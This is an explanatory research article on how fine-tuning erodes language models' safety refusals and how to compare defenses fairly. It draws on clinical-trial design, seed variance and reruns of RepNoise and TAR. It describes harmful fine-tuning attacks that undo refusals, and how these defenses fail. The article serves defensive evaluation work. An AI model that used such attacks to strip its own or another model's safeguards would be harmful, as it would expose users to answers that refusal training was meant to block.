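# Designing fair comparisons of defenses against safety loss during fine-tuning

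## How fine-tuning weakens safety and what a comparison of defenses asks

Fine-tuning means training a finished language model further on a smaller set of examples, such as customer-service dialogues or worked mathematics problems, to make it better at one job. In 2023 researchers began to show that this can also make a model answer harmful requests it used to refuse. Dozens of defenses, methods for preserving a model's refusals during fine-tuning, have appeared since. Researchers mostly test them on different data, against different competing defenses and with different measures, so the published results are little help in choosing between them. Medicine has a similar problem with competing drugs, and some of its rules for designing trials are worth borrowing.

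### What fine-tuning does to refusals

A language model computes its answers using billions of numbers called weights. Developers first set these weights by training the model to predict enormous amounts of text, some of it harmful. They then add refusal training. In its simplest version, they show the model harmful requests paired with refusals and adjust the weights until a refusal becomes the likely answer. Other versions, such as reinforcement learning from human feedback, use people's judgments of which answers are better. Researchers call a model trained this way "aligned".

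Fine-tuning runs much the same machinery again on new data. For each prompt x and desired answer y, it changes the weights θ to reduce the loss

−log p(y | x; θ),

which amounts to making the desired answer more probable. Refusals appear nowhere in this formula. If the new data contain none, nothing in the training protects them.

Full fine-tuning can change every weight. Low-rank adaptation, or LoRA, freezes the original weights and trains a small correction that is added to them. It replaces a weight matrix W with W + (α/r)BA, where B has r columns, A has r rows and α is a fixed scaling number. For a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix and r = 8, LoRA trains 65,536 numbers instead of nearly 16.8 million. Commercial fine-tuning services typically use this method, according to *SafeTuneBed*, a toolkit for testing defenses (Hossain, Vajpayee and Rambhatla, 2025). Providers do not repeat the expensive refusal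 training for each customer, so they assume that the refusals will survive fine-tuning.

Fine-tuning often weakens a model's safety training. Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023), in *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*, gave models 330 harmful instructions before and after fine-tuning and had GPT-4 grade the answers. Fine-tuning OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo on ten harmful examples cost under $0.20 and raised the share of answers with the worst grade from 1.8% to 88.8%. For Llama-2-7b-Chat, an open model from Meta, the share rose from 0.3% to 50.0%. Harmless data also weakened safety, though less. After one pass through Alpaca, a general set of instructions and helpful answers, the share rose from 5.5% to 31.8% for GPT-3.5 Turbo and from 0.3% to 16.1% for Llama-2.

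Fine-tuning also weakens safety in newer models. Guo, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *When Safety Routing Breaks*, fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on just 100 Alpaca examples. The attack success rate, the share of harmful prompts that the model answers instead of refusing, rose from 6.2% to 75.4% under full fine-tuning. With LoRA it was only 2.4% after 100 examples, but it reached 44.8% after 5,000. These are averages of two training runs. The full fine-tuning also cut the model's score on MMLU, a broad knowledge test, from 68.6% to 55.0%, so a careful engineer would probably have rejected that model even without considering safety.

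Not every harmless dataset weakens safety. In experiments collected in the survey *Harmful Fine-tuning Attacks and Defenses for Large Language Models* (Huang, Hu and colleagues, 2024), training on film-review sentiment alone barely changed the harmfulness of Llama-2-7B. *RefusalGuard* (2026), however, reports substantial safety loss in two newer models after ordinary LoRA training on school mathematics, though less than after training on harmful data. Qi and colleagues found that higher learning rates (larger steps at each update) and smaller batches generally made safety loss worse.

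Researchers still disagree about why harmless data weakens refusals. *From Parameter Dynamics to Risk Scoring* (2026) sorts the explanations into those about the model (refusal training mainly affects the first few words of an answer, or a sparse set of weights) and those about the data (some harmless examples resemble the refusal data too closely, or have features that override it). Guo and colleagues tested a related idea, that a few examples push the weights directly against safety. When they fine-tuned on the 100 examples that did this least, attack success still exceeded 52%. They think fine-tuning overrides refusal without erasing it. When they copied the aligned model's final-layer activity at the start of the answer into the damaged model, it regained 96.9% of its lost preference for refusing. Ten safety examples also undid the damage from 100 harmless ones. If Guo and colleagues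 are right, this would help explain why a few examples can change a safety score so much in either direction.

### Where a defense can act, and who is in a position to use it

A defense can act before, during or after fine-tuning, and some methods combine these stages. Vaccine disturbs the model's internal representations during refusal training, before fine-tuning, so that later drift does less harm. Lisa alternates between the customer's data and safety examples during fine-tuning, while holding the weights near their starting point. Safe LoRA projects the LoRA update onto a subspace associated with safe behavior after fine-tuning.

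A provider has to apply a pre-fine-tuning defense only once, but can't be sure it will withstand whatever fine-tuning follows. *Antidote* (2024), which proposes a repair after fine-tuning, reports that both Vaccine and Lisa let through more harmful answers when the learning rate was high or the training long. Repair after fine-tuning has to be repeated for every customer, and it may undo part of what the customer paid for. Li, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models*, paired attacks and defenses from different stages and found that a defense at one stage rarely worked against attacks from another.

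Which of these positions is open depends on who runs the training.

In the accidental setting, nobody is working against the defense. A developer fine-tunes on harmless or unchecked data and would like the model to keep its refusals. The developer can use a defense at any stage, but only if they know there is a problem.

In Huang and colleagues' threat model, a customer who attacks a fine-tuning service with poisoned data controls only the data they upload. The provider controls the refusal training, the fine-tuning algorithm and its settings, and may filter the data or repair the model after fine-tuning. The poison ratio is the share of harmful examples in the upload, and is zero when the upload is harmless.

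An attacker who holds a model's weights controls nearly everything about fine-tuning, including the learning rate and the length of training, and can try again after a failure. The defender can act only before release, because nobody can make the attacker fine-tune the model safely or repair it afterwards. *TAMPERBENCH* (Hossain, Tseng and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark for such attacks, therefore concentrates on defenses that act before fine-tuning.

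Comparing Vaccine with Lisa makes sense for a fine-tuning service but not for open weights, where Lisa is not available. A good result for Vaccine at a learning rate the provider chose is also weak evidence that it works against an attacker who can choose a different one.

### How a results table comes about

Most papers on the service setting build their main table in roughly the same way. In *Antibody*, for example, Nguyen, Le and colleagues (2026) took Llama-2-7B without refusal training and aligned it themselves, with or without a defense at that stage. They then fine-tuned it with LoRA on 1,000 examples from GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, with a poison ratio of 20%. Each finished model answered 699 harmful prompts. The harmful score is the share of answers that a moderation model, a classifier for harmful text, flagged as harmful. To measure utility, or how well the model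 does its legitimate work, they counted correct answers to 1,000 mathematics problems. The figures are averages over three seeds, the numbers that fix the random choices in a training run.

| Method | When it acts | Harmful score (%), lower is safer | Task accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary fine-tuning | no defense | 23.94 | 10.90 |
| Vaccine | before | 23.60 | 11.70 |
| Lisa | during | 5.86 | 9.23 |
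| Booster | before | 9.06 | 16.27 |
| Antibody | before and during | 1.24 | 15.07 |

A comparison needs both the harmful score and task accuracy columns, because a model that produces gibberish would have a very low harmful score. *Panacea* (2025) reports a milder case, in which adding random noise to a fine-tuned model's weights lowered both its harmful score and its task accuracy.

### Three questions in one table

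On this task, Antibody is clearly better than ordinary fine-tuning with no defense, lowering the harmful score by 22.7 points. Vaccine lowers it by only 0.34 points, or between two and three answers out of 699, and on the paper's three other tasks its harmful score was higher than with no defense.

It is harder to say whether Antibody is better than the best rival, because Lisa is the safest rival and Booster the most accurate. Antibody is both safer and more accurate than Lisa. It is 7.8 points safer than Booster but 1.2 points less accurate. On AlpacaEval, a test of general helpfulness, Lisa was safer than Antibody, with a harmful score of 11.44% against 24.18% in a single run of each. Beating Vaccine shows little more than beating ordinary fine-tuning, since Vaccine did no better than ordinary fine-tuning in this experiment.

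Many users want to know whether a new defense is no worse than its rival where it matters, while needing fewer resources or being more useful in some other way. Nguyen and colleagues call Antibody's accuracy "competitive", which suggests the defense meets that standard. But they never say how large a loss of accuracy would have been too large, so the word could describe almost any second-place result.

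A clinical trial randomly assigns patients to treatments, called arms, and compares an outcome chosen beforehand. The designers also decide which question the main comparison will address, because each question needs its own comparison arm and standard of success. A trial can address several questions, but the analysis then has to account for the higher chance of a false positive.

The European Medicines Agency (EMA), which evaluates medicines for the European Union, defines the possible conclusions by means of a 95% confidence interval: roughly, the range of true differences that the data leave open. Take the difference as new treatment minus comparator, on a scale where higher is better. Under EMA's *Guideline on non-inferiority and equivalence comparisons in clinical trials* (2025), so far a draft, the conclusions are these:

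- Superiority: the whole interval lies above 0.
- Non-inferiority: the whole interval lies above −Δ, where Δ is the largest acceptable loss, fixed in advance.
- Equivalence: the whole interval lies between −Δ and +Δ.

For a harmful score, where lower is better, the signs reverse. Whether a defense beats no defense and whether it beats the best rival are both superiority questions, with different comparators. To claim that a defense is no worse than a rival but uses fewer resources, a study must show both non-inferiority on safety and a real saving in resources. Most of the difficulty lies in choosing the margin Δ, which needs separate treatment.

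"No significant difference" does not count as a finding of equality under any of these definitions. It means only that the interval includes 0, which can happen simply because the interval is wide. For example, if the accuracy figures for Antibody and Booster each came from one run on its own 1,000 questions, a rough 95% interval for the difference would run from Antibody being 4.4 points worse to 2.0 points better. (Shared questions and averaging over seeds would probably narrow the interval; variation between training runs would widen it.) The difference would not be significant, but the interval would include the possibility that Antibody's accuracy is more than a quarter lower than Booster's. On the same data, Antibody would fail a non-inferiority test with Δ at 2 points but pass with Δ at 5, so the designers have to fix Δ before they see any data.

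An experiment can also make methods look alike if its attack is too weak to reveal their differences. Nguyen and colleagues repeated their test at several poison ratios. With no harmful data, all five methods had harmful scores between 0.95% and 2.05%, so a study that ran only this version could have reported them as nearly interchangeable. At a ratio of 25%, the scores ranged from 1.29% for Antibody to 29.33% for Vaccine. Trial designers call an experiment's ability to detect a real difference assay sensitivity. The EMA points out that without it, a false finding of non-inferiority or equivalence is more likely, but a false finding of superiority is not.

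EMA considers a trial with three arms scientifically ideal, comparing the new treatment with an established one and a placebo. Doctors often cannot run such a trial because it withholds a working drug from sick people, which is one reason non-inferiority trials exist. FDA's *Non-Inferiority Clinical Trials* (2016), the American regulator's guidance, treats them as a way to show that a drug works, usually where a superiority design is not an option. Researchers who compare defenses have no comparable reason to leave out an undefended model, which takes only some computing time to include. If the established defense clearly beats the undefended model, they know that their test was hard enough to expose a bad defense.

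## What defense papers compare and report

Most defense papers include an undefended model, and they usually add several rival defenses. Within one paper, all the methods face the same poisoned data, so the results table reports an experiment, although the inventors of one method designed and ran it. Comparing results across papers is more like an observational study in medicine, where patients who take different drugs also go to different hospitals and differ in how ill they are. Each team chooses its own models, attack, rivals and settings, and these choices can change a harmful score by more than most defenses do.

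### How much the setups differ

For SafeTuneBed, Hossain and colleagues compared the datasets used by 24 defenses that appeared within about a year. Over 60% of them (at least 15) used a combination of datasets that no other defense used. The count is rough, and the paper's main text doesn't cite all 24 defenses. Two papers count as different even if they share three of four datasets, which exaggerates the problem. But the count also ignores models, poison ratios and training settings, so two papers with identical datasets can still be impossible to compare.

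Some of this variety comes from reusing the setups of earlier papers. SafeTuneBed takes its training schedules for film-review sentiment (SST-2), news topics (AG News) and GSM8K from the papers on Vaccine, Lisa and Booster. Its schedules for general instructions come from Qi and colleagues, and those for dialogue summaries and database queries come from a third team. Researchers developing a new defense probably also take their datasets from the earlier method they build on.

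Four defense papers from 2026 show what the count leaves out. Antibody, by Nguyen and colleagues, strengthens refusal training and then gives suspicious examples less weight during fine-tuning. Lu, Sha and colleagues, in *Safety Anchor*, keep the model's final internal state on a few harmful prompts close to where it was before fine-tuning. Entesari and Fazlyab, in *Beyond Average Safety*, limit how many safety examples may get noticeably worse. In their main experiments, the log-probability of the safe answer should fall by more than 0.1 on at most 5% of these examples. Akram, Yenugu and colleagues, in *Safer Content or Firmer Refusals?*, merge Vaccine and Booster into one method. The table also includes SafeTuneBed's demonstration, which does not promote a new defense.

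| Paper | Rival defenses | Models | Fine-tuning tasks | Poison ratio | Measure of harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nguyen and colleagues | Vaccine, Lisa, Booster | Llama-2-7B, Qwen-2-7B, Gemma-2-9B | SST-2, AG News, GSM8K, AlpacaEval | 20%, also 0–25% | Harmful score on 699 prompts |
| Lu and colleagues | Vaccine, Lisa, Booster, DeepAlign | Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen2.5-7B, Gemma-1.1-7B | SST-2, AG News, GSM8K, AlpacaEval | 10%, also 5–30% | Harmful score on 1,000 prompts |
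| Entesari and Fazlyab | Vaccine, Lisa, Booster, Safe LoRA, SaLoRA, SafeGrad, AsFT | Qwen-3.5-4B, Qwen-3.5-9B, Llama-3.1-8B | SST-2, AG News, GSM8K | 50%, also 5–25% | Harmful score on 700 prompts, percentiles of harm |
| Akram and colleagues | Vaccine alone, Booster alone (no undefended model) | Llama-2-7B | None, only harmful examples | 100% | Moderation score, refusals and keywords on 10 prompts |
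| Hossain and colleagues | Vaccine, Lisa, Safe LoRA | Llama-2-7B-Chat | Seven tasks | 0%, 5%, 30% | Attack success rate by refusal keywords, grades from GPT-4o-mini |

The poison ratio alone can determine how impressive a new method looks. In Nguyen and colleagues' tests on GSM8K, Antibody's harmful score was 0.6 points below Booster's at a ratio of 5%, a difference of about four answers out of 699. At 25%, the gap was 12.2 points. *Adaptive Defense against Harmful Fine-Tuning for Large Language Models* (Hu, Shen and colleagues, 2025) proposes a method that learns how much weight to give each training example. It reports an average improvement of over 50% across ratios from 0 to 100%, with 74.4% at a ratio of 90%. That average isn't comparable to one taken over ratios of 5% to 30%, and it gives a lot of weight to uploads so harmful that a provider would presumably notice them.

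### Repeated runs and who tuned what

| Paper | Training runs behind each figure | Search for the new method's settings | Rivals' settings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nguyen and colleagues | 3, average only (1 for AlpacaEval) | Five values of one setting, on GSM8K | Not listed with the training details |
| Lu and colleagues | Not stated for the main tables | Six values of one setting, on SST-2 | Official configurations |
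| Entesari and Fazlyab | 3, average and standard deviation | Nine combinations, on SST-2 | Copied from the original papers "wherever applicable" |
| Akram and colleagues | 1, with no fixed seed | Seven combinations | Same strengths as in the merged method |
| Hossain and colleagues | 3, averaged | No new method | Mostly from earlier papers |

Only Entesari and Fazlyab report a measure of spread in their main results. Lu and colleagues repeated one experiment three times and show the range of results. That experiment tests how the number of harmful prompts used as anchors affects their own method. They say that averages over three to five seeds are usually considered enough, but when they compare their method with other methods, they report one number per cell and don't state the number of runs.

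All four teams that propose a new method tuned settings on a task that also appears in their main results. Antibody's main results on GSM8K are the same figures as the best entry in its search. A cleaner design would tune on one set of tasks and test on another.

The search didn't always matter much. Entesari and Fazlyab tried their nine combinations on Qwen-3.5-4B and SST-2 at a poison ratio of 50%, a setting that also appears in their main table. The harmful scores ranged from 30.0% to 35.0%, and the combination they adopted scored 32.0%, which was not the best. The safest rival in that setting, Safe LoRA, averaged 36.3%, so the new method would probably have stayed ahead with any of the nine. However, we don't know how Safe LoRA would have scored if it had also been given nine attempts.

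Copying a defense's original settings can make a comparison less fair. Entesari and Fazlyab trained the undefended model on safety data for three passes, but used 20 for Vaccine and Booster, as the original recipes prescribe. Vaccine therefore differs from "no defense" in both the defense and the length of safety training, and their effects can't be separated in the table. Entesari and Fazlyab make this point about Antibody, which they leave to an appendix, but they keep Vaccine and Booster in the main table despite the same problem.

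Papers can also use the same name for very different treatments. Booster has a setting, λ, that controls how strongly it resists simulated harmful updates. Entesari and Fazlyab set it to 5, while Akram and colleagues set it to 0.001, which is 5,000 times smaller. Akram and colleagues also gave the model three passes of safety training at a learning rate one-fiftieth as large. Pooling the two "Booster" rows would average a full-strength treatment with one close to no treatment.

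### The same defense in different hands

Hu and colleagues call Booster the current state of the art. How well it does as a rival depends heavily on who runs it. Three of the 2026 papers happen to include a test on GSM8K with a poison ratio of 10%. All three teams fine-tuned on 1,000 examples for 20 passes at a learning rate of 0.00001. They all scored the answers with the moderation model from BeaverTails, a public collection of harmful prompts and answers. These are the harmful scores, in percent:

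| Method | Nguyen and colleagues, Llama-2-7B | Lu and colleagues, Llama-3.1-8B | Entesari and Fazlyab, Qwen-3.5-4B |
|---|---|---|---|
| No defense | 15.6 | 71.1 | 51.0 |
| Vaccine | 13.1 | 64.3 | 65.3 |
| Lisa | 3.8 | 40.4 | 42.9 |
| Booster | 2.9 | 71.5 | 58.7 |
| The paper's new method | 1.0 | 5.6 | 38.9 |

Booster cuts the undefended model's harmful score by 81% in the first column, doesn't help in the second, and makes the model worse in the third. Lisa is more consistent and does better than the undefended model in all three columns. Entesari and Fazlyab found that both Vaccine and Booster did worse than no defense on Qwen-3.5-4B at every poison ratio and on all three tasks.

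Each of the three teams was promoting its own new method, so all had the same reason to want Booster to look weak, yet their figures for it range from 2.9% to 71.5%. The shared motive can't explain such a wide range by itself, so differences in setup must account for much of it.

The starkest contrast is in Lu and colleagues' tests of Qwen2.5-7B on SST-2. Averaged over four poison ratios, the harmful score was 69.0% with no defense, 61.1% with Booster and 6.1% with the new method. Nguyen and colleagues had tested Booster on the same task with Qwen-2-7B, an older model from the same family. At a poison ratio of 20%, they found a harmful score of 4.0%, while Lu and colleagues found 67.7%.

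Booster is also easy to beat in this comparison, because it acts only before fine-tuning and the new method acts during it. DeepAlign, which also acts during fine-tuning and keeps the opening of each answer close to what the safe model would have produced, averaged 25.0%. The new method's lead over its best rival is therefore 19 points, which is still large but far less than 55.

Booster's collapse could have several innocent explanations, and Nguyen and colleagues' own experiments show how large their effects can be. One is the choice of model. At a poison ratio of 20% on GSM8K, Booster's harmful score was 2.2% on Qwen-2-7B and 22.1% on Gemma-2-9B. Another is the amount of refusal training before the attack. With Llama-2-7B on the same task, Booster scored 9.1% when that training used 4,972 examples and 43.5% when it used 1,000.

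The attack may also have been harder than the matching learning rates suggest. LoRA's scaling factor, α/r, was 4/32 for Nguyen and colleagues and 16/16 for Lu and colleagues. With the optimizer they both used, the same learning rate moves the model's weights roughly eight times as far per step in Lu and colleagues' setup. Their larger batches meant fewer steps, about 625 against 1,250, but this offsets only part of the difference. Tiansheng Huang and Ling Liu, who worked on Vaccine, Lisa and Booster, had already documented in *Antidote* that Vaccine and Lisa are sensitive to harder training.

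The safety data are a likely cause of Entesari and Fazlyab's results. Nguyen and colleagues trained on harmful prompts paired with refusals, whereas Entesari and Fazlyab used answers that BeaverTails labels as safe, which need not be refusals. This "alignment" step made two of their three models more harmful before any attack, raising the harmful score of Llama-3.1-8B from 55.3% to 78.6%. If three passes over these data can do that, 20 passes might well explain why Vaccine and Booster did worse than no defense. The step also sets an easier standard for the new method. The paper credits the method with keeping harm at the level of the aligned model, which for Llama-3.1-8B is 23 points above the level of the model as downloaded.

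Other explanations are less comfortable:

- Old settings on a new model. Lu and colleagues ran the rivals with official configurations, which their inventors had chosen for other experiments, and picked the strength of their own method on the model and task at hand.
- Conditions chosen to suit the new method. A team can settle on a model or a length of training after seeing that its rivals fail there, and the finished paper would look the same.
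- Faulty copies. A defense that does worse than no defense is about what a programming error would produce.
- Flattering original scores. Nguyen and colleagues report that the harmful data in some earlier work, including the Booster paper, had overlapping examples in the refusal training, the attack and the test. A model that has practiced refusing the test prompts looks safer than it is, although overlap with the attack data would push the other way.

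Some papers also contain clerical errors. Lu and colleagues report identical harmful scores for Vaccine on Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B at three of the four poison ratios (61.4%, 61.9% and 69.2%). The Qwen scores average 61.8%, but the printed average is 62.8%, which is correct only for Llama. Someone probably pasted part of one row into the other. The error doesn't affect the new method's scores, but it leaves Vaccine's real result on Qwen unknown. Nguyen and colleagues make a much smaller error, reporting Booster's accuracy for the same experiment as 16.27% in one table and 16.43% in another.

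A team could rule out some of these explanations by first reproducing a rival defense's published score in its original setting, then changing the model, the safety data and the attack one at a time. A failure at the first step would suggest that the team reimplemented the defense incorrectly or that the published score overstated how well it works. A failure at a later step would show which change made the defense fail. The main comparisons in these papers skip these steps and test rival defenses directly in the new setting.

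### Signs of selective reporting

Selective reporting means choosing which results to show or emphasize after seeing them. Signs of it in a published paper can include a measure that changes between tables, a missing dataset, or a strong competing defense that appears only in an appendix. The 2026 papers contain examples of all three, but none proves that anyone hid results, and the papers give reasons for most of them.

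Entesari and Fazlyab's method is meant to prevent the worst failures, so besides the harmful score they report the 90th percentile of the harm probability across answers. For Llama-3.1-8B they report the median instead, explaining that the higher percentiles were close to 1.0 for every defense. That is a sensible reason to drop the column, but "every defense" includes theirs, so the main table no longer shows that their method failed to prevent the worst failures on this model.

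The paper's standard of success also changes. The abstract says the method "consistently outperforms" existing ones, but it has the lowest harmful score in only four of the nine combinations of model and task. For GSM8K, where it never has the lowest, the paper argues that the winner should be the method that learns the task best while keeping harm at the aligned model's level. This criterion fits how the method works and may have been planned from the start, but the paper never says how close to that level a method must stay. On Llama-3.1-8B, the new method had a harmful score of 79.4% and an accuracy of 26.8%. SafeGrad, a rival that removes the parts of each training step that conflict with safety, had 82.4% and 35.8%. The aligned model's harmful score was 78.6%, so SafeGrad wins if a score four points higher is close enough.

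The extra tests at other poison ratios all use Qwen-3.5-4B. On the larger Qwen-3.5-9B, Safe LoRA had a lower harmful score than the new method on every task. The extra tests may use the smaller model only because it takes less compute to train.

Nguyen and colleagues compare their defense, Antibody, with its strongest rival in an appendix. Antibody acts both before and during fine-tuning, so the natural comparison is with a pair of defenses that does the same, such as Booster followed by Lisa. In the main results on Llama-2-7B, the best single rival is Booster, with an average harmful score of 13.1% across SST-2, AG News and GSM8K, against Antibody's 1.3%. In the appendix, Booster plus Lisa gets 1.8%, which shrinks Antibody's lead from nearly 12 points to half a point. On Gemma-2-9B, the pair has a lower harmful score than Antibody, 2.7% against 4.7%, though Antibody is slightly more accurate.

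That comparison omits AlpacaEval, which was Antibody's worst dataset by far and the one where Lisa alone was safer. Cost could explain the omission, since GPT-4 judges the helpfulness of the answers and the team had already limited AlpacaEval to one run to save money, but the harmful score doesn't need GPT-4.

Akram and colleagues report five measures, and no method is best on all of them. Their merged method has the best moderation score (0.315, against 0.401 for Booster alone; lower is better), but Booster alone keeps more refusals (50% against 20%). A paper that reported only one of these two measures would have shown a clear winner, and readers could not have known that the other had been measured. If a new method and an existing one were equally good and were scored on five unrelated measures, the new one would lead on at least one measure 97% of the time (1 − 1/2⁵). Real safety measures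 are related, so the true figure is lower, but still well above one half.

When a paper prints one number per cell, readers can't tell whether it comes from the best seed. If scores across seeds roughly follow a bell curve, the best of three runs falls on average 0.85 standard deviations below the mean, and the best of ten about 1.5. Entesari and Fazlyab's method had a standard deviation of 3.2 points on Qwen-3.5-4B and SST-2, so reporting only the best of three runs would make its score look about 2.7 points better. That is more than its 2.3-point lead over Safe LoRA there, though a standard deviation estimated from three seeds is itself uncertain. A gap like the one between 61.1% and 6.1% is far too large for lucky seeds to explain.

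Nobody knows how often defense papers report results selectively, and published papers alone can't show it. Measuring the rate would require knowing what each team planned and ran, as well as what it published. A dataset may be missing from a paper because the defense failed on it, because testing on it cost too much, or because nobody thought to use it. In medicine, researchers can compare a trial's registered plan with the final article, but these defense papers mention no such plan. Earlier drafts and public code might reveal a few dropped experiments, but only ones the team had made public.

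Counting the visible signs would also be misleading, because they are easiest to find in the most open papers, and a team that disclosed less would show fewer of them. Nguyen and colleagues published the comparison that Antibody lost. Akram and colleagues disclosed their ten prompts and single runs, and reported that a repeat of one configuration kept 40% of refusals, compared with 20% in the first run.

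## How much results change when the same experiment is repeated

When Akram and colleagues repeated one configuration, the share of refusals doubled. The harm score before the attack was 24 in one run and 32 in the other, while the moderation score was nearly the same (0.315 and 0.329). They fixed no seeds, so nobody can tell whether the second model was safer or just happened to produce better answers. Two larger studies, from December 2024 and June 2025, repeated experiments often enough to begin separating these explanations.

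### Training noise and generation noise

Training noise is the variation between models trained with the same recipe. The models differ because the order of the examples and, with LoRA, some of the starting values depend on the random seed. Generation noise is the variation between answers from one finished model. A language model normally picks each word at random according to its predicted probabilities, and a setting called temperature controls how often it picks unlikely ones.

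At temperature 0 the model always picks the most likely word, which removes most generation noise but perhaps not all. *The Instability of Safety* (2025) reports that 7.8% of prompts still flipped between refusal and compliance at temperature 0, compared with 19.4% at temperature 1. Testing each prompt only once put 7.6% of them in the wrong category. Many of these errors cancel out in an average over hundreds of prompts, but they matter a lot in a test with only ten prompts.

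*Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (2025) separates generation noise from the noise that comes from having chosen these questions and not others. When two defenses answer the same prompts, they share part of this question noise, so it affects the difference between their scores less. Training noise doesn't cancel in this way. For a fixed set of prompts, suppose a team trains R models and collects K answers to each prompt from each model. The variance of the average score is then

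σ²(training)/R + σ²(generation)/(R × K),

where σ(generation) is the standard deviation of one model's score when it answers each prompt once. Collecting more answers shrinks only the second term. A team that tests one model a hundred times will know that model's score very precisely, but not what the next training run would give.

How much each source contributes depends on the experiment, as two studies outside safety research illustrate. *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026) compares training runs that differ only in their seed, using temperature-0 answers to a 1,000-question benchmark. The variation between runs was about twice the ±3.4 points of question noise expected for a benchmark of this size. *Unlearnable, or Unmeasured?* (2026) examines how consistently models from different seeds sort problems by difficulty. Retesting one fixed model produced about 81% as much disagreement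 as appeared between seeds, so most of the apparent training noise in that study could have been generation noise.

### Five seeds on the same harmless data

Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues (2025), in *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency*, studied how much a safety score varies when nothing important about the experiment changes. They tested no defenses. They fine-tuned two small models, Llama-3.2-1B and Mistral-7B-v0.3, on two harmless instruction sets, Dolly and Alpaca, with 14,624 examples each. For each of the four combinations, they used five seeds and saved a checkpoint (a copy of the weights) after each of five passes through the data, which produced 100 checkpoints. A side experiment, in which Llama learned from its own answers to the same questions, produced another 50.

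They tested every checkpoint on the 440 unsafe requests in SORRY-Bench, a public benchmark. A model trained for the purpose judged whether each answer substantially helped with the request, and the harmfulness score is the share of answers that did.

Fraser and colleagues tested single models five times each at temperature 0.7 to isolate generation noise. Scores generally varied more for fine-tuned models than for the originals. One fine-tuned Llama refused a request for abuse aimed at Asian students and scolded the user, then complied when given the same request again.

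They compared the five seeds at temperature 0 to look at training noise, and at temperature 0.7, where both kinds of noise act. In the most extreme case, Llama after four passes through Dolly scored 0.73 with one seed and 0.82 with another.

If scores roughly follow a bell curve, the range of five runs averages 2.33 standard deviations. A range of 0.09 therefore implies a standard deviation of about 0.09/2.33 = 0.039, or 4 percentage points. The difference between two single runs would have a standard deviation of 0.039 × √2 = 0.055. If a team compared a defense with an exact copy of itself, using one run of each, it would find a gap of more than 5 points in over a third of such comparisons.

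With 440 prompts and an average score near 0.775, the standard deviation from generation noise is at most √(0.775 × 0.225/440) = 0.020, and it reaches that value only if every prompt has the same chance of a harmful answer. So if the total standard deviation of 0.039 is about right, generation noise accounts for at most about a quarter of the variance, and training noise has a standard deviation of at least 0.033.

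The estimate of 0.039 is rough, though. A range of 0.09 over five runs is compatible with any standard deviation from about 0.02 to 0.11. Fraser and colleagues also singled out this case because it was the most extreme, which pushes the estimate up. If all 20 combinations of model, dataset and number of passes had the same noise and were independent, the largest of their ranges would typically be about four standard deviations, and the true standard deviation would be nearer 0.022. They aren't independent, because five checkpoints come from each run. I would treat 0.039 as a cautious figure for planning rather than a typical one. The number of runs needed then depends on the margin a study sets.

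Their finding that fine-tuning made the models substantially more harmful held up across seeds, with increases larger than noise could explain in all four combinations. The effect of temperature on Llama was smaller and less certain. Llama's average score was always higher at temperature 0.7 than at 0, but the ranges overlapped so much that a team using a single seed could have found the opposite.

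Fraser and colleagues also fine-tuned GPT-4o-mini through OpenAI's service. The fine-tuned models were on average safer than the original, probably because OpenAI had added safeguards. But scores varied widely across the five seeds, even at temperature 0. They repeated only the Alpaca runs, which cost $17.42 each, because a run on Dolly cost $37.95.

Repeating fine-tuning with different seeds captures only part of the training noise, because the starting model also came from one random run. In *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks*, Chang, Kuo and colleagues (2026) measured this with 150 small models, using 25 recipes for the pretraining data, three pretraining runs per recipe, and two seeds per run for the later training that includes refusals. They collected 20 answers per model to each of 3,212 adversarial prompts, which made generation noise very small. The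 data recipe explained 49% of the variance in how often models failed, the pretraining run 32% and the later seed 19%, all with wide uncertainty intervals. Comparing two recipes using one model of each gave the wrong order 23.4% of the time, judged against the average of all six models per recipe.

Teams that test defenses can change the fine-tuning seed, but they can't download a second Llama that Meta trained on the same data with a different seed. So a result that holds across many fine-tuning seeds may still depend partly on chance in a single pretraining run. Testing on several model families helps, although they differ in much more than the pretraining seed.

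### Rerunning the tests of RepNoise and TAR

The best-known reruns of defense experiments concern two methods from 2024 for protecting open weights. Domenic Rosati and colleagues developed RepNoise, which trains a model to turn its internal representations of harmful material into random noise. They reported that the model still refused over 90% of harmful questions after fine-tuning on up to 10,000 harmful examples. *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (2024) introduced TAR, which first suppresses dangerous knowledge and then trains the model against simulated attacks. The paper tested TAR against up to 26 attackers with different budgets, data and settings.

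Qi, Wei and colleagues reran some of these tests on the inventors' released models in *On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (2024; published at ICLR 2025). The original RepNoise code always presented the training examples in the same order and generated answers without randomness, so it gave the same result every time. Qi and colleagues shuffled the examples and ran each attack five times, otherwise keeping the original code, data, settings and harm classifier.

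The published results fell within the range of the five runs, and the code reproduced them when shuffling was turned off. But at two of the three attack strengths, the model defended with RepNoise was, in its worst run, almost as harmful as the undefended model after the same attack. The original experiment was perfectly repeatable only because its randomness was fixed, which also hid how much the results depended on it.

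For TAR, Qi and colleagues measured accuracy on multiple-choice questions about hazardous biology, where guessing gives 25%. TAR's inventors had reported that two of three attacks failed completely and the third restored accuracy to about 45%. These figures again fell within the range of five reruns. In the most successful rerun of each attack, accuracy exceeded 60%, close to the model's accuracy before TAR.

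Qi and colleagues used one released model per defense, so all of this variation comes from the attack. Retraining the defense with a new seed would add more variation, which their reruns don't measure.

Whether the worst run or the average matters more depends on who is doing the fine-tuning. An attacker who holds the weights can repeat a failed attack and keep the most harmful model. A developer who fine-tunes once on harmless data gets only one result, so the average and the spread describe their risk better. With more runs, the worst result tends to look worse and the best result better, so a fair worst-case comparison needs the same number of runs for every method, including the undefended model.

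### Problems that more seeds would not reveal

Qi and colleagues also replaced the defense developers' training code with a widely used public version, keeping the main settings the same. Attacks on RepNoise became more consistent and left it as vulnerable as the undefended model. Attacks on TAR also generally became more stable and successful. This wasn't an exact repetition, because the two sets of code differed in small details, such as which parts of the text counted toward the loss. But the results show that a defense can appear to work because the attack code works badly.

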